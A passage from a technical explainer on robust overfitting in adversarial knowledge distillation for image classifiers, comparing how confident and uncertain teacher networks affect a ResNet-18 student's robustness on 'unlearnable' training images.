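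In another experiment, the researchers gave the unlearnable images random labels and kept the correct labels on the rest. A ResNet-18 still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on the unlearnable images, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it did with the correct labels. Giving random labels to the same number of learnable images did serious damage. So the correct labels on the unlearnable images had taught the network almost nothing that helped it withstand attacks on new images.

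They also looked at the test images that a network classified correctly under attack at its peak but not at the end of training. With plain adversarial training, these made up 10.2% of the test set. The final network still classified over 95% of them correctly without an attack. A network that had lost the only view it could use on these images would probably have failed on the clean versions too. The pattern fits memorised noise better, since the noise does no harm until an attacker exploits it.

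### High-entropy and low-entropy teachers

The paper measures a teacher's uncertainty by its entropy, which is zero when the teacher gives one class all the probability and about 2.3 when it gives ten classes 10% each. The researchers choose a teacher by its average entropy on the unlearnable images, after an attack on the student. Finding the exact unlearnable set takes 60 networks, so they approximate it with the training images that one adversarially trained network misclassifies at its peak.

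Across 19 public robust networks, this measure had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy. The teacher's robust accuracy was not a useful predictor of it.

The table compares two of these teachers, using a ResNet-18 student and five distillation methods. The low-entropy teacher (0.059) has 66.10% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the high-entropy one (1.882) has 57.71%. AdaAD and IGDM are newer methods in which the teacher also labels the attacked image. "Late loss" is the number of percentage points by which robust test accuracy falls from its peak to the end of training.

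| Method | AutoAttack, low entropy | AutoAttack, high entropy | Late loss, low entropy | Late loss, high entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% | 8.04 | 0.40 |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% | 7.62 | 0.71 |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% | 7.42 | 0.31 |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% | 8.03 | 0.50 |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 52.73% | 5.06 | 0.71 |
| Average | 40.68% | 50.59% | 7.23 | 0.53 |

The choice of teacher mattered much more than the choice of method. The average for the low-entropy teachers is close to the 40.85% that Lee and Chung measured for plain adversarial training, which is consistent with the theorem that confident soft labels act like hard labels.

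But late overfitting accounts for only about half of the difference. At the end of training, the two groups of students averaged 42.46% and 54.97% accuracy under PGD, a gap of 12.5 points. Adding back the accuracy lost late in training puts their peaks at roughly 49.7% and 55.5%, so a gap of nearly six points existed before the decline. The theory describes what happens once the student has learned the robust feature, so it explains less of this earlier gap.

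The two teachers differ in architecture and training data as well as entropy. Lee and Chung's earlier paper has a cleaner comparison, in which they used a single teacher and mixed increasing amounts of the true label into its soft labels. Robust overfitting increased as the labels became more confident, which is good evidence that confidence itself does harm. But the mixing changed the labels on every image, so it doesn't show that the harm comes from confidence on the unlearnable ones.

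The earlier paper also proposes a remedy, weighting each image's loss by the teacher's entropy on that image. With one low-entropy teacher, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.76% to 50.35%. Part of the gain came from averaging the student's weights over the later epochs, which alone raised the older method's accuracy to 48.18%.

Another prediction is that the teacher's confidence matters less when there are fewer unlearnable images. The next table shows the robust test accuracy of ResNet-18 students trained with each of four teachers. Each teacher is named after the first author of the paper that introduced it, and its entropy is in brackets.

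| Budget | Unlearnable images | Chen (1.906) | Rebuffi (1.582) | Bartoldson (0.872) | Gowal (0.198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18% | 81.42% | 79.89% | 79.46% |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 71.13% | 66.70% | 65.47% |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 62.12% | 55.05% | 52.34% |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 53.48% | 44.39% | 41.85% |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 44.46% | 37.27% | 35.31% |

At a budget of 2/255, the students of the least and most confident teachers differ by less than one point, while at 8/255 they differ by almost 14 points. A smaller budget makes the task easier, which could also narrow the gap, but the theory did predict this pattern.

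### Does the student lack capacity, or the right labels?

In both Zhou and Pei's account and Lee and Chung's model, the student's capacity determines whether a teacher helps, but the two differ on what soft labels can do. For Zhou and Pei, a clean teacher's labels contain information about a missing view, and a large enough student can learn the view from them. In Lee and Chung's model, no label can teach the student to detect $v$, and the good teacher helps by giving no information about the unlearnable images.

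Experiments that vary only the student's size can't easily separate these explanations, because a larger student should differ in both respects. It should be better at learning views from a clean teacher, and there should also be fewer images that it can't learn and on which a confident teacher can do harm.

Self-distillation experiments show that a teacher can harm its student even when the two have the same capacity. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 adversarially and used two saved versions of it, one from its peak and one from the final epoch, to teach new ResNet-18s. The version from the peak reduced robust overfitting, while the final version made it worse. Because the students had the same architecture as the teacher, the final version couldn't have been using a feature that they couldn't represent. It had presumably become confident on hard images by memorising them, which supports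 the claim that confident labels are harmful.

### Are the unlearnable images single-view samples?

No one seems to have tested this, including the researchers who identified the unlearnable images.

Lee and Chung's model looks very similar to the multi-view model. If $u$ stands for wheels and $v$ for headlights, every image in their data is a single-view sample, and the unlearnable images are the cars that show only headlights. In both models, a network that has learned to detect wheels memorises those cars, but in the multi-view model it could have learned to detect headlights if more images had shown only headlights.

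But the random seed can't explain why these images are unlearnable. If each network learned one of two equally likely views, all ten networks would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing an image that showed only one view. Even if all 50,000 training images were single-view, they would all miss only about 50. Ten adversarially trained ResNet-18s all missed the same 8,360. These images could still be single-view if their one view is hard to learn whatever the seed, like the complex features that networks ignored in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

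The attacker's budget complicates the comparison further. The number of views in a clean photograph doesn't depend on the attacker, but a strong enough attack would turn an image with one robust view and several fragile ones into a single-view sample, and would leave no views in an image that had only fragile ones.

Kawano and colleagues' method for counting views could test whether unlearnable images are mostly single-view samples. If they are, a clean network should find fewer sufficient views in them than in the learnable ones. A low count wouldn't be conclusive, because this method finds fewer views in hard images anyway, but a normal count would be strong evidence against the idea.

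### What this implies for clean teachers

Lee and Chung studied only robust teachers, so what follows is an inference from their theory and not one of their results.

Chen and Lee noted that a clean network's predictions on CIFAR-10 are close to hard labels, so a clean teacher at a temperature of 1 should be a "bad" teacher. Its labels on the unlearnable images would have $q$ close to 1, and the student should be about as robust as it would be with ordinary adversarial training.

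Zhou and Pei found that clean teachers made small students less robust and large ones more robust. If the teachers' labels were equivalent to hard ones, both changes should be near zero. Other parts of the loss functions may account for some of this, but the teachers' confidence alone explains neither change.

A higher temperature should help by making the teacher less confident, as long as the teacher was already less sure about the hard images. Suppose there are two classes, and the teacher scores the correct one 10 higher than the other on an easy image and 2 higher on an unlearnable one.

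| Temperature | $q$ on the easy image | $q$ on the unlearnable image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

At a temperature of 5, the easy image still has a fairly confident label, while the push to memorise the unlearnable image starts at 0.10 instead of 0.38 and disappears once the student reaches a probability of 0.60. But if the clean teacher has memorised the unlearnable image and labels both images with equal confidence, a higher temperature would weaken the useful labels as much as the harmful ones. The multi-view hypothesis also predicts a benefit from higher temperatures, but for a different reason.

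Chen and Lee trained the high-entropy teacher in the five-method comparison with LTD, so it learned from the softened predictions of a clean network. LTD also trains a student to be less confident than its teacher, which may be why the student's entropy is so high in this case. The high-entropy network could be a good teacher simply because it is uncertain, but it could also have picked up views from the clean network and passed them on.

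One test would be to take a confident robust teacher and replace its labels on the unlearnable images with equal probabilities for every class, which contain no information about views. If students trained this way did as well as they do with the LTD-trained teacher, that teacher's uncertainty would be enough to explain its success.
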